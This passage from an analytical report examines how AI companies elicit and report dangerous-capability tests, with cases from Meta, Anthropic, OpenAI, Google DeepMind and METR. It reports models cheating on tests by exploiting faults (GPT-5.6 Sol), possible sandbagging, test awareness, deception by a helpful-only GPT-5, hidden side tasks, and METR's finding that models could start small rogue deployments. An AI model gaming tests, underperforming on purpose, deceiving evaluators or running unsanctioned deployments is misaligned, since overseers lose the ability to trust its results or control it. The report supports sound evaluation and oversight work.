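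Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when a scaffold also powers a commercial product. The developer can still say, without publishing the code, that the scaffold has a command line, condenses its history and matches the one in the product. Contamination is a reason to protect the questions, but not settings such as the number of attempts. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test, and that developers can redact sensitive words such as the name of a pathogen.

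For details that really are sensitive, they suggest that the developer show everything to an independent third party, who would then publicly confirm that the elicitation followed best practice. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation when a developer withholds details for security reasons. The 2026 index records whether each company commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations, and the entry for all nine is "Not Mentioned".

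Developers also have a less respectable reason to withhold details, which is to avoid criticism. If a developer discloses in a card that testers made one attempt per task, critics can object that attackers will make more. Omitting the number gives them much less to criticise. As long as buyers and regulators don't hold such omissions against a company, the companies that disclose the most will also attract the most specific criticism.

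## Critiques based on public reports and repeated tests

When a system card describes a developer's tests, outsiders can check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. If a test is public, they can also rerun it with better elicitation. They don't need the developer's permission to do either, but they can't see the logs and unpublished results that might explain a strange score.

### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

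In April 2024, on the day it released Llama 3, Meta published automated tests of whether language models can exploit flaws in software. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) gave each model short programs with planted flaws. No model did very well, and the paper concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which an input too long for the memory set aside for it spills into the memory next to it. The model had to write an input that would overwrite a neighbouring number with a value in a certain range. It earned 0.5 for changing the number and 1.0 for bringing it into the range. It saw the program's source code but had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

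Glazunov and Brand (2024), members of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically difficult, because human researchers work by forming guesses and testing them. They reran two groups of Meta's tests with Naptime, a scaffold that let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the software automatically checked whether it had worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00.

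The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores in Meta's paper and in the Project Zero runs.

| | Meta's paper | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, shortcut removed | Not tested | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

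Most of the gain on buffer overflows came from letting the model reason and use tools rather than from repeated attempts. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20, and all the successes were partial, with inputs that happened to be about the right length. A single attempt with Naptime reached 0.71.

The gain on the memory corruption tests, where the model had to make a program crash, is less clear. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects crashes more reliably, which by itself raised the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. They also found that some programs had an unintended shortcut in which an unexpected character was enough to crash them. After they removed it, 20 attempts with Naptime scored 0.55 instead of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the plain prompt. Their headline result for these tests, a rise in the top score from 0.24 to 0.76, therefore combines better elicitation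 with changes and faults in the test.

In the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman cites the rise from 5% to 100% as an example of extremely poor elicitation by Meta. The numbers are right, but the 5% was an OpenAI model's score, and Glazunov and Brand didn't test any version of Llama. Their results show that Meta's method could miss a capability almost completely, but they don't show how much it missed in Meta's own model.

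Meta's conclusion may still have been correct in 2024. Glazunov and Brand thought tools like Naptime needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. In Meta's tests, there is always a bug and the model always knows where the input goes, whereas a real attacker has to find a promising place to look. Stein-Perlman also accepts that the model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but he objects that Meta's tests could not have shown this.

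Better elicitation didn't help every model much. With 20 attempts, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the plain prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand noted that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls together. Although they had set out to fix weak elicitation, they also found that their own prompt had limited some models. Adding one sentence that told the model to find and exploit a vulnerability raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

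### What Meta did next

Meta published its next set of tests, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024), in July 2024, about a month after Project Zero's results. The paper cited Naptime and acknowledged that tools and scaffolding could improve scores, but it kept the plain prompt for the exploit tests and left these improvements to future work. On those tests, Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%. That comparison is useful for ranking models under the same conditions, but it doesn't show what either model could achieve with a debugger.

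Wan and colleagues also simulated a ransomware attack. In 85 runs, Llama 3 models issued commands from a Linux machine equipped with hacking tools and tried to break into a Windows server. The models found open ports but never exploited a flaw. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tried advanced prompting, and that skilled attackers who fine-tuned the model or put it in an agent framework might do better. They still rated the risk of successful autonomous attacks as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities".

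The paper clearly fails attacker parity because it describes an attacker with better methods than its testers used, then bases its risk rating on the weaker test. This failure matters more because Meta published the model's weights, so anyone could add the missing tools.

In Meta's defence, a month is a short time to redesign a benchmark, and the paper openly listed the missing techniques as limitations. Wan and colleagues also treated Naptime as a reason to keep publishing benchmarks. They were right, since Project Zero could find the problem only because Meta had released its tests.

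Other parts of the work were more careful. Meta used helpful-only versions of Llama 3 in its phishing tests. It also ran a study in which 62 employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking challenges with and without the model. Novices completed 22% more stages with its help, but their results varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Wan and colleagues warned that the study could detect only large effects, so it couldn't rule out modest help for novices.

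Meta's disclosures about Muse Spark show that its elicitation had changed considerably by 2026. Its 2024 conclusion about cyber attacks is also out of date. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on a set of hacking challenges were fairly flat through late 2024, mostly below 25%, then rose sharply in the second half of 2025. *ExploitGym*, a later benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, found that frontier models could exploit a non-trivial share of them.

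### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RE-Bench

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet after concluding that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. Some of the evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared models with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts at the same tasks.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the model averaged 0.2386 on modified versions of four RE-Bench tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to the reference solution the model received at the start, and 1 to an expert's solution. The card describes the very slight improvement over the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), widely known as Sonnet 3.6, as "within the noise".

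Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already tested Sonnet 3.6 on these four tasks and got a score of 0.51, whereas Anthropic got 0.21. The system card's text doesn't state an average for the older model, so both figures come from him. On his numbers, changing the evaluator raised the score by 0.30, compared with 0.03 from changing the model. A reader would have learned very little from Anthropic's results about how fast its models were improving at AI research.

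Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores" because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce in a future release. Stein-Perlman assumes the real difference is that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. He allows that Anthropic may have had a good reason for this, but thinks it should have explained the reason.

Scoring may also explain the difference. METR's report gives the best score from several runs, and METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) also describes keeping the best of several attempts. If METR calculated 0.51 this way and Anthropic averaged individual runs, the two numbers measure different things.

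If a model scores 0.7 in three runs out of ten and zero in the others, its average is 0.21, but the best of four independent runs would average about 0.53. A gap like the one between Anthropic's and METR's results could therefore appear even if both had used the same prompts and scaffold. Stein-Perlman acknowledged in an earlier post that METR's reporting seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

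The discrepancy is good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could score well above 0.24, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's engineers had elicited the model badly. Anthropic could have settled the question by running METR's set-up on one task, or by publishing both the average and the best of several runs. Small samples are another reason for caution. Readers discussing *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* advised treating total RE-Bench scores carefully because there were so few runs.

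Correcting the RE-Bench score probably wouldn't have changed Anthropic's decision. If the scales match, METR's 0.51 was still only about halfway to the expert's solution. Anthropic also relied on two tests of software engineering with explicit thresholds:

- The model solved an average of 23% of 42 difficult problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software bugs. The threshold was 50%.
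- It succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, on a task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file. The threshold was 20%.

The SWE-bench result leaves a fairly wide margin, but the file task result does not. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in four or fewer of 30 trials about 26% of the time. Anthropic described the result as below its threshold "but close to it".

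Newer models have made this dispute largely historical. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's published logs and scores each run as pass or fail, lists a score of 0.97 for Claude Opus 4.6. This score isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2025 scores, but it suggests developers can no longer use RE-Bench to rule out much.

### One attempt or ten

Both software engineering results measured how often the model succeeded on a single attempt. Stein-Perlman objects to this practice in tests of AI research, where he says OpenAI and Anthropic gave models only one attempt. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that "a model passing a task 10% of the time can likely be easily improved".

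Anthropic's argument for pass@k is that an occasional success shows the model has most of the necessary ability, and that a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might make it succeed reliably. The ten attempts therefore help estimate how much performance could improve with more elicitation. This argument would apply even if users had only one attempt, whereas the usual argument for pass@k assumes that users will try repeatedly and keep whatever works.

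Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials on the file task, so a random selection of ten of those trials would include at least one success about 82% of the time. The model would therefore probably have passed the task under the earlier rule, but it failed under the rule in the system card.

There is also a reasonable case for single-attempt scores, because they directly measure how reliably a model succeeds. Anthropic's threshold concerned whether a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and its software engineering test measured whether the model could "reliably" do most of the tasks. A researcher who succeeded once in ten tries would be of limited use if a colleague had to check all ten results.

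This defence is weaker where answers are easy to check. A program can run each version of some code and keep the fastest, and automated tests can reject many faulty solutions to a software problem. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a post written within hours of the launch, Anthropic used this kind of selection for some of the headline scores it advertised on SWE-bench Verified. It generated many solutions, discarded those that failed visible tests and chose the best of the rest. On two other benchmarks, the company generated 256 answers per question and used a scoring model to choose one.

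Anthropic also published ordinary single-attempt scores for comparison, so the advertising wasn't misleading. But its system card doesn't describe any similar selection for the 42 difficult problems in the safety test, which came from the same benchmark. Anthropic had a more powerful method for this kind of problem and apparently didn't use it where a low score supported the release. This criticism is stronger than the one based on the RE-Bench discrepancy because it doesn't depend on comparing two organisations' infrastructure.

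The criticism of single attempts applies to the AI research tests, not to the system card as a whole. For the same model, Anthropic allowed 5 to 30 attempts on cyber challenges and chose the best of several answers in its biology tests.

Google DeepMind changed its scoring after publishing a result. Stein-Perlman reports that its model first scored about 0.15 with one attempt on the company's only AI research test, and about 0.72 when the company recalculated the result with multiple attempts. For a sense of scale, a model that passes a test 15% of the time would pass at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time, though the pass@k formula behind this estimate doesn't apply directly if the test gives partial credit.

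Both of Google DeepMind's numbers are correct. The lower one is what a user can expect from a typical run, and the higher one is what someone could get by paying for many runs and keeping the best. Few people would repeat a task dozens of times by hand, but an automated research system easily could. A developer that publishes only the lower number therefore omits the result that matters most for automated research.

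### High scores without an explanation

Poor elicitation is only the secondary complaint in Stein-Perlman's post. His main one is that companies report results that often look strong and don't explain why these results show that the model is safe. His examples come from reports published by June 2025:

- **OpenAI:** o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation, meaning that it could soon no longer distinguish between strong models. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have put them over the threshold.
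- **Google DeepMind:** The company said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It published six multiple-choice results without any human scores for comparison.
- **Anthropic:** The company said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

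Better elicitation wouldn't solve these problems. If o3 already outperforms experts, a better prompt can only raise its score further. Readers lack the reasoning that connects the score to the conclusion. OpenAI might have argued, for example, that novices fail mainly at laboratory work, which written questions don't measure, and readers could then have judged that argument.

Stein-Perlman also calls the thresholds for two of Anthropic's Claude 4 tests absurd, including the threshold for an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Anthropic's similar trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how such a threshold can go wrong. Anthropic employees who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 27% on average without the model and 57% with it, about 2.1 times as high. Anthropic had concluded that a fivefold or greater improvement in a real-world trial would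 mean significant additional risk, and 2.8 times or less would be acceptable. It adopted a similar threshold for this written trial.

Scores can't exceed 100%, so even a perfect model could have improved a group's 27% starting score by only about 3.7 times in this trial, short of the 5-times figure. The 2.8-times figure was reachable, since it required an average of about 76%, and Anthropic had separately named an 80% average as a sign of dangerous capability. The result therefore had some meaning, but a reader who saw only "2.1 times, compared with a danger level of 5" would have thought the model much further from danger than it was.

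A developer can also stop mentioning that a test no longer works. Anthropic said in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that it no longer considered LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, a valid way to rule out dangerous capability. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 said that the new models were below the threshold on this test and didn't repeat the warning.

Stein-Perlman thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He accepts that better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort. So regulators could require these explanations immediately, before settling how many attempts or which scaffold a test needs.

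### How far the criticism goes

Stein-Perlman calls his examples of poor elicitation "cherry-picked" and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. Yet he concludes that reported capabilities are, overall, substantially weaker than the models' true capabilities. His examples can't support such a general claim. The Meta result concerns an OpenAI model, the RE-Bench gap may come partly from scoring, and Google DeepMind corrected its own figure. The examples show that large errors occur at several leading companies, but not how common those errors are.

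Critics are also more likely to publish a repeated test that finds a large error than one that finds nothing, so the public record looks worse than the typical test. Some results did hold up. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 through a third-party host, without the developer's help, and found no significant evidence of autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models. DeepSeek had made no safety claim for METR to check, but the result shows that outside tests don't always reveal a hidden ability.

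Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cyber tests are probably the best example of adequate elicitation among these cases. Anthropic gave the model standard hacking tools, let it manage several terminal sessions, tested a helpful-only version and allowed repeated attempts. The model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. Anthropic skipped the hardest challenges because the model had done too poorly on the medium ones, which seems reasonable given the help it had received. But the system card doesn't state a token budget, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have solved more in longer runs. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* praised the card as a whole, calling it "a proper system card" after many weaker releases.

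Stein-Perlman accepts that the visible parts of companies' elicitation are sometimes good. He also thinks Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous, although the company didn't state its thresholds.

One objection to his argument is that companies may be right to set thresholds that look too high. Most tests consist of short, self-contained tasks, whereas real projects require a model to keep track of far more information over weeks or months. A model could match an expert on the test and still fail at the real work. If so, moderate under-elicitation matters less, because even a much higher score wouldn't prove that the model is dangerous. This could justify a high threshold, but the company would still have to explain why it chose one. It wouldn't justify a weak scaffold, because a test that is easier than real work should at least measure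 how well the model can do those easier tasks.

Stein-Perlman doubts that better tests would make much difference, because he doesn't expect companies' results to have much effect in practice on their safeguards or their decisions about training and release. He seems too pessimistic, given that OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic chose stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude Sonnet 4. But each company made the decision itself, and outsiders couldn't tell whether a more thorough test would have changed it.

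Repeating a developer's tests has become harder since 2024. Project Zero needed only public tests, ordinary API access and 20 short attempts per task. By 2026, the strongest results could depend on much larger token budgets and on testing frameworks that outsiders don't have.

Developers don't have this problem when they investigate their own low scores, as OpenAI did after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC Prize's puzzle games. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the cause, but a developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a hacking or biology test, because a low score there makes the model easier to release.

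## Reviews by evaluators with access

Developers who cooperate with outside evaluators may give them a model before its release, a version that doesn't refuse requests, internal documents, or answers to their questions. With this access, evaluators can investigate a low score that the developer has little reason to question.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain for harmful tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model themselves on biology tasks related to creating threats, with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. This training went well beyond the basic fine-tuning that Anthropic's policy required at the time.

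OpenAI concluded in the model card that the hacking version performed about as well as its earlier model o3 and stayed below the "High" threshold. But although the study was designed to find the worst case, OpenAI described the cyber results as likely lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially.

OpenAI hired SecureBio to test the biology version. SecureBio found that it generally did better than DeepSeek's R1, then the most capable open-weight model available for comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

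METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method but did not test gpt-oss. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the same method on o4-mini. It asked only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise, or what a better-funded group could do with them.

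METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran the models |
| Train the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Show how biology and cyber scores change with more computation per task | Published this for one test, by METR's count |
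| Define the attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Added a definition to the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Explain what makes a model "High" capability | Described a "holistic process" but did not publish the thresholds |

OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology tests, so a low score on the fourth, ProtocolQA, could have kept gpt-oss below the threshold. Without relevant training data, a low score would have been weak evidence that the model lacked the capability. Before the release, METR's advice improved elicitation on the test most likely to affect the result.

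OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as incorporated. METR's own tally comes to eight, probably because it treats the explanation of the threshold as only partly done. In the model card, OpenAI gives reasons for declining just three recommendations from all its reviewers:

- It did not apply best-of-N scaffolding, which picks the best of several answers, to every evaluation. It had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little further gain.
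- It kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, although the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, because dropping it would have left a major gap.
- It did not adjust the comparison with closed models for refusals, because those models had rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks.

The decision on best-of-N scaffolding may have been sensible, but it depends on OpenAI's forecast of what the full test would have found.

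When METR asked about the thresholds again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not how close the results came to the thresholds.

### GPT-5 and the developer's assurances

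METR tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. The estimate for o3 was 1.5 hours. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to copy itself and survive independently, or to seriously mislead researchers about its abilities.

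METR also checked whether weak elicitation or sandbagging could explain the result. It was confident that GPT-5's failures were real on at least seven tasks the model never solved. An automated scan of 789 runs found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but METR staff who read transcripts found that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested and once correctly named the test. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have underperformed on purpose, although it thought current models were very unlikely to do so undetected.

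Since testing could not settle every question, METR asked OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI stated, among other things, that:

- it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results
- it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that drastically improved performance.

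The last assurance addresses the risk that the developer may have a better scaffold than outsiders do, a problem they can't solve alone. But it covers only known techniques with a drastic effect, and OpenAI could have decided that a 50% improvement wasn't drastic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the assurances made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. That seems reasonable, since a false written answer, if discovered, would embarrass OpenAI more than silence. However, outsiders can't judge how carefully OpenAI worded the answers, because METR redacted the specific language, as Sato, of METR, confirmed in an online comment. He added that no redaction affected METR's conclusions.

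METR was also concerned about timing. The risks it examined could arise while OpenAI used the model internally or if someone stole the weights. So if METR had found serious danger, the best time to add protections would have passed before it received access.

In November 2025 METR had even less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It received an early version on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the later version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The evaluation took two weeks, about half of the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example of enough time.

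The elicitation was fairly thorough despite the schedule. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and below one hour with OpenAI's coding-agent software, also called Codex, although it could not run both on exactly the same tasks. An evaluator who assumed the developer's product was the best way to run the model would have greatly underestimated the model's capabilities.

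OpenAI again gave assurances, including that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. METR did not independently verify these assurances and assumed they were true.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has no reliable score

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. The model exploited faults in the test software or used forbidden shortcuts, for example to find out what a hidden test was checking.

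METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success had raised the estimate by only about 40%.

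METR scored attempts in which the model cheated in three different ways, and it does not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement. Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

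Giving a model more tokens wouldn't fix cheating. METR believes that prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. Repairing the faults that the model exploited would also help. Both take time, and a more capable model may find new faults.

Suppose a developer had set its dangerous level at 100 hours. Under METR's usual method, the model would be well below it, since the upper bound of the confidence interval is 40 hours. If cheating counted as success, the model would be far above it. A developer should therefore commit to a rule for counting cheating before the test, because choosing the rule after seeing the results would let it choose its own conclusion.

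METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that depends partly on the developer's own evidence.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

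METR also reviews developers' written arguments that their models are safe. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in 2026 it reviewed two reports covering Claude Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 from 11 February to 4 March. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found very limited evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do autonomously. It also objected that Anthropic had not used strong elicitation, such as fine-tuning, to find out how well the model could hide its reasoning.

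METR and Anthropic also disagreed about a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic had called its result an approximate upper bound on performance "with maximal elicitation", but METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic also told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The published score could therefore have overstated the model's performance in Anthropic's set-up and still have been below the best performance the model could reach.

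METR's other review was about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Because the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It in effect asked them to forecast the elicitation gap, by judging whether modest improvements to scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

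Three respondents initially thought this likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

The survey's answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who all put the chance at 40% would have given Anthropic the same reassuring result as 16 who put it at zero. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) expresses doubt that employees can judge the upper limits of elicitation, especially for a model they have barely used. It recommends a larger survey with an option such as "below 1%".

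METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have used those months of use to justify the release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used these models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) outlines the elicitation. METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and compared the results with what the companies' own staff got from the models.

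METR found that the models could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks requiring strategy or stealth. METR concluded that the models could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the models could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a determined attempt to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

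METR calls its own exercise the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The approach addresses METR's earlier complaint about timing because evaluators can assess a company's internal models periodically instead of waiting for a release. Comparing tests with everyday use may also reveal an ability that a benchmark missed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

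### Budgets, versions and disabled safeguards

The UK's AISI has tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated attacks. AISI estimates that one of these, an attack on a corporate network, would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that the model was the first to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

A newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed one simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, because two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time if each made ten attempts. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that capability estimates can change meaningfully without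 a new model release. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore publish a score that is too low.

The effect of the token budget also depends on the model. The Decoder notes that in AISI's results, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones improve steeply beyond 1 million tokens. A 1-million-token cap would have barely lowered GPT-4o's results, but it would leave much of Mythos Preview's capability unmeasured. Developers therefore can't safely reuse last year's budget, even if it was more than enough for last year's models.

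A helpful-only version of a model doesn't refuse requests, so refusals don't lower its score, but its other behaviour may differ too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of runs in tests meant to provoke deception, while the helpful-only version did so in 28%. Evaluators still need the helpful-only version, but they may have to watch it more closely for attempts to mislead them.

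### How the findings compare with developers' own

The outside reviews mostly supported the developers' conclusions. Irregular (then called Pattern Labs) found that GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company judged that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 completed none of the simulated attacks without hints.

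But OpenAI's results also contain signs of under-elicitation. The smaller GPT-5 reasoning model did better on the simulated attacks than the larger one. OpenAI says this is probably because the larger model typically stopped sooner. It might have scored higher if the testers had made it keep working.

The number of attempts mattered too. ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one simulation when OpenAI first tested it, but succeeded once in the 30 attempts OpenAI made for the GPT-5 card. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 30 would fail all 16 independent attempts about 58% of the time.

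Agreement between METR and a developer is weaker evidence than it may appear, because METR's conclusions rely partly on the developer's statements and scores. The outside reviews have been more useful for exposing weak evidence, such as Anthropic's survey, than for providing a second measurement.

### Access, money and permission to publish

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. This support can be valuable because full evaluations are expensive. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which may one day have to judge the tests of companies that supply METR's tokens. A company could withdraw its support after a harsh review, but none of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

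Evaluators probably depend on developers more for access. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, it carried out 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which METR could test without the companies' help. AISI is a government body, but it too needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or switch off a model's safeguards.

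METR's agreements also give developers some control over what METR publishes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR still warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

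OpenAI asked for one deletion from METR's gpt-oss review. While discussing OpenAI's criteria for High capability, METR had mentioned differences between the draft and published papers, and OpenAI considered the draft confidential. Those criteria were the subject of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully adopted.

Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the two Opus 4.6 reviews but did not use it. The only redaction was METR's rewording of a minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had vetoed one. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

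These arrangements may not fully meet the EU Code's rules for external evaluators. The Code requires evaluators to be financially independent, and it is unclear how free tokens affect that independence. It also forbids providers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could see the model's visible reasoning only without zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep records of those tests. METR may have agreed to this, but an evaluator with two weeks to finish is not in a strong position to refuse.

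## How outsiders can verify elicitation quality

An outside evaluator can fairly easily judge whether a developer has described its tests clearly, but judging how far the reported score falls below what the model can do is much harder, because nobody can observe the model's maximum capability.

For a particular model, test, scoring rule and attacker's budget, let S be the best attainable score and R the score the developer reported. The elicitation gap is

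g = S − R

A score is genuine if the model neither cheated nor trained on the answers. A genuine reported score can't be higher than the best genuine score the model can reach, but it can be lower. If an outsider runs the same test and gets a higher genuine score, the reported score falls short of the model's best by at least the difference between the two. If the outsider's score is no higher than the reported one, the run sets no upper limit on the shortfall.

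Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 30% on 100 hacking tasks. A university group reaches 45% with the same model, so the developer's result understates what the model can do by at least 15 percentage points. A second group reaches only 28%, which it might get whether the model's ceiling is 30% or 80%. The second result doesn't weaken the first, because only the highest valid score counts.

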